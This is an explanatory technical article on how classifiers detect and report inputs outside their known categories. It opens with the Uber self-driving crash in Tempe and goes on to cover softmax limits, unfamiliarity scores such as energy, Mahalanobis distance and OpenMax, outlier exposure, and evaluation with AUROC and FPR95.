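# How AI systems should recognize and report inputs that fit none of their known categories

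## When an input fits none of the available categories

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a genetic variant, to one category from a fixed list. Its developers choose these known categories in advance and supply training examples for each. In use, the program will sooner or later receive an input that belongs to none of them. Two related fields of machine learning study what should happen then. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known categories correctly while rejecting all others. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data, whether or not their category is new.

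A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can go wrong. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running experimental self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

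The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, using lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), it changed the label to "other", and at 4.2 seconds it changed it back to "vehicle". The label switched between those two several times from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact. It then changed to "bicycle", to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and back to "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds.

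The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a goal typical of its category (a vehicle, for instance, follows its lane). Each change of label made the prediction worse, because the software then discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", treated it as standing still, and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was already in the car's path. The design also did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held back braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to guard against false alarms.

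The misclassification was one cause among several. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a video on her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow for jaywalking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran its own simulation, using the crash's sensor data and a revised version of the software that included these and other changes. Uber reported that the revised version recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact.

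The Tempe software had a label for unknown objects but no safe way to handle them. It treated them as stationary, which was itself a guess. The software also had a "pedestrian" category, so the woman belonged to a known category but was in a situation the designers had left out.

### Why an ordinary classifier must choose

Most classifiers have no "other" category. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption. For a model trained on cats and dogs, the implicit assumption is that nothing else exists. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe always returning a prediction as both the key function of such models and a drawback. Training draws boundaries between the known categories, and these boundaries divide up the whole space of possible inputs, including regions far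 from any training example. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *Managing the unknown in machine learning*, describe this as over-occupied space. An unknown input therefore always falls in a region assigned to some known category, and the classifier often places it in that category with high confidence.

In a neural network the last step of the arithmetic enforces the choice. The network computes one number for each category, its logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

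p(category k) = e^(logit of k) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all listed categories

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses receives a photograph of an airplane and computes logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. Softmax exponentiates these to get 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, then divides each by their sum, 58.3. The result is 93.6% cat, 4.7% dog and 1.7% horse, so the classifier reports "cat, 94%". The three probabilities must sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The 94% measures only how strongly the network favours cat if the picture has to be one of the three. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6, −9 and −10, which might look like weak evidence for every category, produce the same 94%.

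A network trained to separate cats from dogs can give an airplane a high logit for cat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a network learns only the features useful for telling the two animals apart. If an airplane happens to have some of those features, the network may label it with confidence, although to a person it resembles neither animal.

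Softmax can express uncertainty between known categories. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits can learn to divide its probability between 1 and 7 when a stroke could be either. But *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a softmax layer in isolation does not become less confident far from the training data. A whole network is often less confident on unfamiliar inputs, though not reliably. A system that treats a low top probability as equivalent to an unfamiliar input will therefore mishandle both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs.

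### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 is an ambiguous input because it belongs to a known category, but the evidence does not settle which. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, define true ambiguity as a property of the data that exists when more than one category has a non-zero probability of being correct, however good the classifier. A network's uncertainty is weak evidence of true ambiguity. From a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, they examined the 300 images on which a network spread its probability most evenly and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. Many of the rest were clear digits that the network classified poorly. When categories truly overlap, more training examples of the same kind do not help, because the missing information is not in the input.

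The airplane is a novel input, meaning its true class is not among the known categories. Every available answer is wrong, and gathering more pictures of cats will not change that.

Covariate shift occurs when a known category appears in an unfamiliar form. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a network trained on photographs of dogs is tested on drawings of dogs. A correct label exists, so the network should find it rather than reject the drawing as foreign. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) introduces a separate measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, to account for the tension between coping with a shift and detecting it.

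Some inputs are too poor or malformed to judge, such as a black frame from a broken camera. Covariate shift can gradually become severe enough to cause this. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2025 experiment in which the AI model Claude had to name the place shown in increasingly blurred versions of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. Claude named the bridge from the sharp image but answered Lake Como, in Italy, under heavy blur, when a person would have asked for a better picture. Its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% throughout.

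The literature does not use the terms "semantic shift" and "covariate shift" consistently. Li and colleagues call the arrival of new classes semantic shift and distinguish it from covariate shift, while Valdenegro-Toro includes new classes under covariate shift. In one common test, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection must reject pictures from Places, a collection of scenes. Wang and colleagues observe that this test changes both the categories and the look of the images, so a good result does not show which change the detector picked up. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists cleaning up the input, discarding it and retraining the model.

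### Abstaining, flagging novelty and deferring

A system that abstains gives no classification and reports that it has given none. Hendrickx and colleagues write the model's possible outputs as the known categories plus one symbol for rejection. A system that flags novelty makes a stronger claim, because it reports and records that the input appears to belong to no known category. A system that defers passes the decision to a named person or to another system.

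A system can use these responses alone or in any combination. A photo archive's classifier could use all three on the airplane by withholding a label, logging the image as outside the known categories and sending it to an archivist. For a blurred picture, it only needs to abstain and ask for another. A hospital system can defer an ambiguous scan to a radiologist without suggesting that the disease is new. A system can also flag an input and still answer. For example, a wildlife camera could file an animal under "fox" as the nearest match and record that it is probably an unlisted species.

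Weiss and colleagues consider a network that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the scan shows a type of implant that was rare in the training data, the system should ask a human expert for a label, which can then be used to retrain the network. If the scan is of a familiar kind but contains too little information, the system can report a probability, and the patient can decide whether to have further tests. If the file is not an ultrasound image at all, the system should refuse to make a prediction and raise an alert. A single "low confidence" message would hide these differences from the people who have to act on them.

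Some methods signal ambiguity and novelty separately. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique for two-category problems that returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. A set with one label counts as an answer. Two labels mean that the system cannot tell the categories apart, and an empty set means that neither is plausible, which the paper treats as a sign of novelty. This sign can be wrong, because an unusual member of a known category can also produce an empty set.

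Clinical genetics is a useful comparison because its laboratories have an official class for insufficient evidence. When a test finds a variant, a difference in a person's DNA, the laboratory uses a scoring system to classify it as pathogenic (causes disease), benign (does not), or, if the evidence is too weak or conflicting, a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). A VUS is mostly a case of ambiguity, because the variant either causes the disease in question or does not, and nobody can yet tell which. A patient whose symptoms match no known disease may be a case of novelty, with a condition that no one has described. But a known disease in an unusual form, the medical counterpart of covariate shift, can look the same at first. Special programmes for undiagnosed patients try to find out which it is.

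### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

Nearly all rules for rejecting an input use a score, which measures how unfamiliar the input looks, and a threshold, the score at which the system stops treating the input as known. There are many ways to compute the score, and the simplest uses the softmax probabilities.

A hypothetical test set contains 20 photographs of cats, dogs and horses and 5 of airplanes, each with an unfamiliarity score between 0 and 1. Eighteen of the animal photographs score below 0.30, one scores 0.50, and an odd photograph of a horse scores 0.80. The airplanes score 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

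| Threshold (lower scores accepted as known) | Animal pictures accepted, of 20 | Airplanes accepted, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 3 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known one. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of an animal and an airplane. The airplane has the higher score in 96 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means perfect separation.

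FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of novel inputs that the system accepts as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. Here, 95% means 19 of the 20 animals. The strictest threshold that accepts 19 animals lies just above 0.50, and it also accepts one airplane in five, so the FPR95 is 20%. The same scores give an AUROC of 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1.

Real results show a similar gap. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing and used the spread of its probabilities as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still gave some of the clothing very confident digit labels. Weiss and colleagues tested the same pairing with the same kind of score and got an average AUROC of 0.80 across four network designs. They had deliberately included ambiguous digits in the training data, which may explain part of the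 difference. An AUROC measured with one network and one pair of datasets can't be assumed to hold in a new setting.

A detector's performance also depends on the kind of difficult input it is given. In the same experiments, Weiss and colleagues compared 16 detectors on several kinds. A score based on the highest softmax probability reached 0.96 at telling ambiguous digits from ordinary ones, but only 0.79 on the clothing. A score based on distance, which measures how far the network's internal response lies from its responses to training examples, reached 0.98 on the clothing but only 0.31 on the ambiguous digits. A value so far below 0.5 means that this score usually rated the ambiguous digits as more typical than the ordinary ones. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because the images were small and greyscale and the network had deliberately been trained on ambiguous digits.

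Newer evaluations test the two abilities separately. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025), which uses the Dirty-MNIST collection, reports one AUROC for digits that resemble two numerals and another for clothing. Weiss and colleagues object that the makers of Dirty-MNIST's ambiguous digits used an uncertainty detector to help select them, so the images may be unusually easy for similar detectors and unusually hard for others. They advise developers who need to catch every type of difficult input to run several different detectors side by side.

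## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Some detectors score an input using the network's softmax probabilities, some use its logits, and others use its features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input and pass to the last layer. Other methods change how developers train the network. The underlying theory dates to 2013, when *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, gave the problem its first formal definition. The paper's central idea is open-space risk.

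### Open-space risk

An input with d features is a point in a space of d dimensions. The training examples of dogs form a cloud somewhere in that space, and open space is the region far from any training example. For the category "dog", let f(x) be 1 at every point where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 everywhere else. Open-space risk is the share of the territory labelled "dog" that lies in open space:

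R(f) = ∫ f(x) dx over O ÷ ∫ f(x) dx over S

O is the open space labelled "dog", and S is a ball large enough to contain both O and all the training dogs. Each integral measures the volume labelled "dog" inside its region, so the risk runs from 0 to 1. Far from the data, nothing favours one label over another, so any "dog" label there is a guess.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and labels the input a dog if the sum exceeds a fixed value. The boundary is a flat plane, and every point on one side of it counts as a dog, however distant. Scheirer and colleagues studied the support vector machine, which places this plane to leave the widest possible gap between the training dogs and the other training examples. This works well for separating the known categories, but the dog side has no outer limit. In their illustration, a raccoon falls on the dog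 side of a plane that separates dogs from frogs and birds.

Suppose the training examples of dogs occupy an area of 10 in a two-dimensional space, and the boundary cuts a circle of radius 10 in half. The half labelled "dog" has an area of 157, so the risk is 94%. With a radius of 100, the risk is 99.9%. The risk approaches 100% as the circle grows, because the region labelled "dog" has no outer edge.

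If the region labeled "dog" is too small, it will exclude real dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of open-space risk and a constant times the error on the training data. Their classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and labels an input "dog" only if it lies in the slab between them. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that the slab is smaller than half the space but still unbounded. Later methods made the probability of membership fall as an input moves away from the training data, which bounds the region on every side.

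The last layer of a neural network is also linear, since it computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. A theorem in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) shows that the risk can nevertheless be bounded. If the inputs have a limited range, as pixels do, and the network applies a finite number of bounded operations, all its features fall inside a finite box. A classifier can then label everything outside the box "unknown". But almost all of the box may contain no training data, so the theorem gives little practical protection. Bendale and Boult had already acknowledged in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that a network's outputs may be bounded in theory, but they countered with "fooling images", patterns that mean nothing to a person but that a network assigns to a category with near certainty.

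### Scores from the last layer

The most common score is the highest softmax probability. With the sign reversed, so that a larger value means a less familiar input, it is:

maximum softmax probability: −max p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of category k. Two other scores use the logits, written z(k), without converting them to probabilities:

maximum logit: −max z(k)

energy: −T × ln(sum of e^(z(k)/T))

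T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. With T at 1, the sum inside the logarithm is the total that softmax divides by, so energy retains the quantity that this division removes.

| Logits for cat, dog, horse | Highest softmax probability | Highest logit | Energy (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 11, 10 | 93.6% | 14 | −14.07 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4 | −4.07 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 49.5% | 4 | −4.70 |

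The first row could come from a clear photograph of a cat, and the second is the airplane from the earlier example. Softmax gives both pictures the same probabilities, but their maximum logit and energy scores differ by 10. The third row has equal logits for cat and dog, as an ambiguous input might. It looks the least familiar of the three by softmax, but slightly more familiar than the airplane by energy, because its two high logits together contribute more than the airplane's single high logit.

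Logit-based scores help only if novel inputs produce smaller logits. Apart from any constant term, a logit is the product of the feature vector's length (its magnitude), the length of the category's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the magnitude affects every logit. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, chose the maximum logit because earlier work had found smaller magnitudes for novel inputs. The developers of PostMax, a later scoring method, found the opposite on large datasets, according to van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*. PostMax therefore divides each logit by the magnitude before computing a score. Developers can't assume that if novel inputs have smaller or larger magnitudes in one network, the same will be true in another.

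### OpenMax and its "unknown" category

Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, uses the whole pattern of logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks, whales and large fish, but barely raises those for birds or baseballs. A fooling image can raise the hammerhead logit without reproducing the rest of the pattern.

After ordinary training, OpenMax averages the logits of all correctly classified training images in each category. It measures how far each image lies from its category's average and keeps the largest distances, 20 per category in the published experiments. These show how far a genuine member can stray. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, supplies a curve for such data, the Weibull distribution. For a new input at distance d from a category's average, the fitted curve gives the probability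 that the input is an outlier:

F(d) = 1 − e^(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

The fit determines a shift τ, a scale λ and a shape κ for each category. The formula applies to distances above τ.

OpenMax then reduces the highest logits (the top ten in the experiments). If it revises α categories, the one ranked i keeps this fraction of its logit:

w(i) = 1 − ((α − i) ÷ α) × F(d)

OpenMax adds up the amounts taken away and uses the sum as the logit of a new category, "unknown". It then applies softmax to all the logits, including the new one. It rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold. The algorithm printed in the OpenMax paper mistakenly has e^(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ) in place of F(d), which would make the weight rise with distance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the intended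 behaviour, in which small weights give a high value for "unknown".

The airplane picture, with logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, originally scored 94% for cat. If it lies so far from the average cat that the cat logit keeps only a quarter of its value, and the other two stay the same, the logits become 1 for cat, 1 for dog, 0 for horse and 3 for "unknown". Softmax turns these into 76% for "unknown", 10% each for cat and dog, and 4% for horse.

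Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network that chose the right category for about 57% of ordinary test images from ImageNet. The test contained 50,000 images from the 1,000 known categories, 15,000 from 360 other categories and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold, a gain of about 4.3 percentage points. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images, but it often accepted images from novel categories that closely resembled a known one, such as another type of shark. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more novel images, but also more known ones.

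Sun and Dong (2023) report in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* that many later methods abandoned extreme-value scores because of the computation involved. Softmax with a threshold remained widely used.

### Distance and density in feature space

Other scores measure distance between features. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, give standard versions of two of them. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's feature vector φ with the average μ(c) of each known category c:

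d(c) = (φ − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ(c))

The score is the smallest d(c), so an input far from every category's average scores high. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary, individually and together, within the known categories. Using its inverse gives deviations more weight in directions where training examples vary little. For example, if two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to d(c) along the first feature and 16 along the second.

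The nearest-neighbour score doesn't summarize a category by its average. It finds the k training examples closest to the input and takes their mean distance:

unfamiliarity = (1/k) × sum of ‖φ − φ(i)‖ over the k nearest training examples

Bhatti and colleagues use k = 5. This score can handle a category that forms several separate clusters, such as dogs seen from the front and dogs seen from the side, but the system has to store the training features and search them. Before computing either distance score, they rescale every feature vector to length 1, which discards the magnitude that the maximum logit and energy scores use.

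GHOST, another method in van den Bergh and colleagues' comparison, combines the two kinds of evidence. It measures how many standard deviations each feature lies from its average in the predicted category, adds these up, and divides the highest logit by the total. A low result means the input is unfamiliar, so an input with a high logit can still count as unfamiliar if its features are unusual for the predicted category.

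A generative model takes another route, by learning how the training data are distributed. It assigns each input a probability density p(x), and the score is −ln p(x). One type of generative model, a normalizing flow, converts each input through reversible steps into a vector u that follows a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density is then easy to compute:

ln p(x) = ln p(u) + ln |det J|

J, the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to x, corrects for the stretching and squeezing in the mapping from x to u. OpenHybrid, published in 2020, attaches a flow to a classifier's features, trains the two together and uses the density as its score. It achieved a reported AUROC of 0.950 on a test with six known and four novel categories from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Vaze and colleagues got much lower results when they retrained it with about a tenth of the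 training passes and a tenth of the batch size. Unfamiliar inputs can also have high density, a problem covered in the next section.

Sun and Dong describe a related family of methods based on reconstruction. A network learns to compress and rebuild images of known categories, and the score is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. These methods assume that the network will be less accurate at rebuilding images from categories it has never seen.

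### Training with outside examples

None of the scores described so far require training the network on examples from outside its known categories. Developers can also collect such examples, such as photographs of vehicles for an animal classifier, and use them in training to stand in for the novel inputs that will arrive later.

Ordinary training minimizes −ln p(correct category), the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled examples. Outlier exposure adds a penalty for each outside example:

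penalty = −(λ/K) × sum of ln p(k) over all K known categories

The constant λ sets how much the outside examples count, and a common value for images is 0.5. The penalty is smallest when every category has the same probability. If the network gives an outside example, such as an airplane, probabilities of 93.6% for cat, 4.7% for dog and 1.7% for horse, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 2.40. If each category had a probability of one third, it would be 1.10. Training teaches the network to spread its probability evenly on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the highest softmax probability a more useful score.

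A variant called objectosphere acts directly on the features. For outside examples, it penalizes the squared magnitude of the feature vector. For known examples, it penalizes any squared magnitude below a set minimum. This pushes the feature vectors of outside examples towards zero and keeps those of known examples away from it.

The simplest option is to add an "other" category. A network with K known categories gets K + 1 outputs, and it trains with the ordinary loss on data where every example from outside the known categories is labeled "other". Object detectors often handle image background this way. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) adds a "garbage class" for recognizing human actions in video, and rejects an input when that class gets the highest probability. Van den Bergh and colleagues instead ignore the extra output when they compute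 a score, because a high probability for "other" already lowers the probabilities of the known categories, and a low one doesn't show that the input belongs to any of them.

Bendale and Boult object that nobody can train on every possible unknown. For example, an "other" category trained on vehicles and furniture may not respond to an unfamiliar animal. Their method, OpenMax, avoids training on unknowns by building its "unknown" category from distances to known examples, although they did use a sample of outside images to tune its settings.

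### Better classifiers reject better

By 2021 researchers had published many specialized methods, most of which reported large gains over the softmax baseline. Vaze and colleagues asked how much of the gain came from the methods and how much from better training of the underlying classifier. They found that networks that were more accurate on their known categories tended to be better at noticing new ones, although one might expect such networks to be too specialized to do so.

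The experiments compared three methods, the softmax baseline and two versions of ARPL, all trained with the same small network. The datasets were handwritten digits, house numbers and collections of small photographs. Some categories in each dataset were used for training and the rest appeared only as novel inputs, with five different splits between the two. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known categories correlated with AUROC for novel ones at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

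The larger experiment tested existing networks, trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories, on two sets of 1,000 novel categories. The "easy" set was unlike the known categories, and the "hard" set was close to them. The correlation was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard set. Among ResNet networks alone, it was 0.99 or higher on both. A vision transformer, a different type of network, didn't fit the pattern, but it had already been trained on the supposedly novel categories.

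A correlation alone would not show that better accuracy causes better rejection. Vaze and colleagues therefore improved the baseline's training with longer runs, more varied versions of the training images and label smoothing, which replaces absolute certainty in the training labels with slightly softer targets. They then changed the score as well:

| Test | Earlier softmax baseline, AUROC | Softmax, better training | Maximum logit, better training |
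|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 |

Most of the gain came from the training. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of these tests, switching from softmax to maximum logit added only 0.003. With the same improvements, the stronger version of ARPL performed almost the same on average as the maximum-logit baseline.

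Vaze and colleagues explain this through calibration. When a calibrated classifier reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. They expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable warning. But calibration concerns inputs that belong to a known category, so it doesn't directly guarantee that an animal classifier will report low confidence when shown an airplane.

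The same study changed how researchers judge the difficulty of a test. Scheirer and colleagues had proposed a measure called openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories ÷ (test categories + target categories))

Target categories are those the system should identify. The similarity of novel categories to known ones affects performance far more than the number of novel categories does. With 1,000 known categories, going from 1,000 novel categories to 10,000 raises openness from 0.18 to 0.59, but when Vaze and colleagues did this with randomly chosen categories, performance fell by only about 0.6 percentage points. Moving from the easy set to the hard set, which has the same number of categories but ones more similar to the known categories, lowered performance by 5 to 6 points.

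Two results from 2026 fit the correlation, one with accurate classifiers and one with a weak classifier. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) tests two networks that identify individual cattle from photographs of their muzzles. Both identified over 99% of the enrolled animals correctly, and they detected unenrolled animals with AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.996. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tests the detection of unfamiliar seizure types in recordings of brain activity. The classifier got only 55% to 74% of known seizures right, depending on which type the researchers held out. Energy reached an AUROC of 0.642, compared with 0.551 for maximum softmax probability, but this improvement did not make up for the weak classifier. The two tasks differ too much for these results to test the correlation, though the seizure paper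 identifies classifier accuracy as a limit on any such score.

### Results on pretrained networks

Developers now often start from a large pretrained network, freeze its weights and train only a small classifier on its features. Bhatti and colleagues compared four scores on three frozen networks. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are image classifiers, while CLIP learned to match images with text. The known categories were six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and frogs, horses, ships and trucks were novel. The AUROC values were:

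| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than chance on two networks but among the best scores on CLIP, apparently because CLIP's features group the images in a way that makes distance informative. Even with CLIP, an energy-score threshold that caught 95% of novel images would also have rejected about 38% of known ones.

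These figures need careful interpretation because a network pretrained on a broad collection of images has almost certainly seen frogs and trucks, so the categories were novel only to the small classifier on top. A bigger network also does not guarantee success. Vaze and colleagues' small network, trained from the start on its known categories, averaged 0.936 over five such divisions of CIFAR-10, better than any combination in the table.

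The ranking of scores also changes with the data. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, compared nine scores on features from BioCLIP 2, a network pretrained on images of living things. They trained one small classifier on African animals and another on Swedish ones, then tested both on animals outside their training categories, such as zebras and giraffes. PostMax ranked first on the African data (AUROC 0.942) but seventh on the Swedish data (0.806). NNGuide, which adjusts confidence by distance to nearby training examples, ranked seventh on the African data (0.929) and first on the Swedish data (0.978).

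Huo and colleagues' score was less sensitive to the change, at 0.934 on the African data and 0.954 on the Swedish data. It turns the distances from each category's average into one set of probabilities and takes a second set from softmax. An input counts as familiar if the two sets agree and each is concentrated on few categories. Plain softmax reached 0.931 and 0.912, so the more elaborate method gained almost nothing on the African data. Nearly all the unlisted animals were African species, and differences in how the photographs looked may have made them easier for the Swedish classifier to spot.

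Vision-language models, which connect images and text, let a user name the categories in words when using the model. They don't need a fixed list of categories, but some concepts can still be unfamiliar to them. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tests 37 such models and variants on 560 concept phrases, using the same rule to set each model's recognition threshold. Recognition difficulties were widespread across the models. The benchmark deliberately keeps hard cases, so the results show where recognition fails but not how often it would fail in everyday use.

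### Magnitude collapse

Whether outside examples help depends on how closely they resemble the known categories. Van den Bergh and colleagues split a detector into a method of training the network and a method of scoring its outputs, and tested five of each in every combination. A system scores points on their main measure only if it accepts a known input and labels it correctly, and it loses points for accepting novel inputs.

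On small tests with four known categories, all three methods that used outside examples did better than ordinary training, by up to 5.9 percentage points. On ImageNet, the advantage of outlier exposure and objectosphere shrank as the outside examples became more similar to the known categories. In the hardest test, both did worse than ordinary training under most scores. The extra "other" category, trained with the same images, did not show this decline.

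The difference lies in the feature magnitudes. Outlier exposure and objectosphere push the features of outside examples towards zero. If an outside example closely resembles a known category, that category's features shrink as well. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse. No score applied afterwards can repair it, because the known category overlaps with the unknowns and with other known categories. A network with an "other" output instead has to give outside examples a probability near 1 of being "other", which in practice requires large feature magnitudes for them too.

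They reproduced the effect with handwriting. The known categories were digits, the outside examples were the letters a to m, and the novel inputs were the letters n to z. A handwritten 1 can look like an i or an l, and a 9 like a g or a q. With outlier exposure and objectosphere, the system accepted and correctly labelled only 58% to 89% of the 1s, depending on the score. For digits other than 1 and 9, it did so over 96% of the time. An average over all digits would largely hide the loss.

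Combining the "other" category with PostMax produced the largest gain in the hardest ImageNet test, 8.3 percentage points. Combining Objectosphere with a score that uses magnitude lost up to 1.2 points. A transformer, another type of network, showed a similar pattern in the middle test. These results partly answer Bendale and Boult's objection, since the outside examples helped the system reject categories they did not include. They also show that a method's success on a small benchmark is poor evidence that it will work in a larger system.

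### Beyond images

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, tested a novelty score on three datasets, including one from industrial control systems. They make small random changes to a trained network's weights, average the resulting predictions and measure how far the average is from the original prediction. Predictions changed more for known inputs than for novel ones, so they treat a small change as a sign of novelty. The scores overlapped where categories overlapped, and the method needs two more classifiers to sort the doubtful cases.

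Text classifiers face the same problem when a customer's request matches none of the services on offer, or a document comes from an author outside the known group. The standard approach, as Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, describe it, converts each text into a feature vector z of length 1 and compares it with a representative vector μ(c) for each category:

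familiarity = max μ(c)ᵀ z

The system scores a text by the cosine of the angle between the text's vector and the closest category's vector. It accepts the text if the score reaches a threshold. It can err by accepting a novel text, rejecting a known one, or accepting a known one under the wrong label.

Erlygin and Zaytsev adapted HolUE, a face recognition method, to predict all three. It combines the text's position relative to the known categories with an estimate of how precisely the network can place the text. The network may not be able to place a vague request precisely, and even a clearly worded request may fall between two categories. A small network trained on past errors merges the two signals.

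They measured how well discarding the most uncertain decisions first removed errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than discarding at random. With a threshold that accepted 10% of novel texts, HolUE scored 0.73 on customer requests, while the simple rule of treating decisions near the threshold as uncertain scored 0.15. On questions from Yahoo Answers, HolUE scored 0.79 and the simple rule −0.18. HolUE had no advantage on news articles with a threshold that accepted 20% of novel texts, where it scored 0.41 and the simple rule 0.42.

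## Why unfamiliar inputs are missed, and what can be guaranteed

Most of the scores described so far come from a network trained only on its known categories. Li and colleagues argue that such a network cannot reliably detect novel inputs, whichever score developers compute from it. Theorists have studied the related question of under what conditions any method can learn to recognize novel inputs from known examples alone.

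### The argument against scores from a classifier

The argument starts from the fact that a classifier learns only the features that separate its known categories, which is also why the airplane was labelled "cat". A classifier for cars and trucks doesn't need features that separate trucks from dogs, so it can give a dog nearly the same features as a truck.

A distance score then rates the dog as familiar. Scores based on logits or softmax probabilities instead measure the network's uncertainty about which known label to assign. That uncertainty can be high for a known input, such as a photograph of a car and a truck, and low for a dog that the network mistakes for a truck. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which known category an input belongs to, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all.

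When two inputs have the same features in a network, no score computed from those features can tell them apart. Li and colleagues call the resulting error irreducible, but it is irreducible only for that network, since different training could produce features that separate the two inputs. Only experiments can show how often features overlap in practice.

### Evidence from features and logits

Li and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another small network, trained on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

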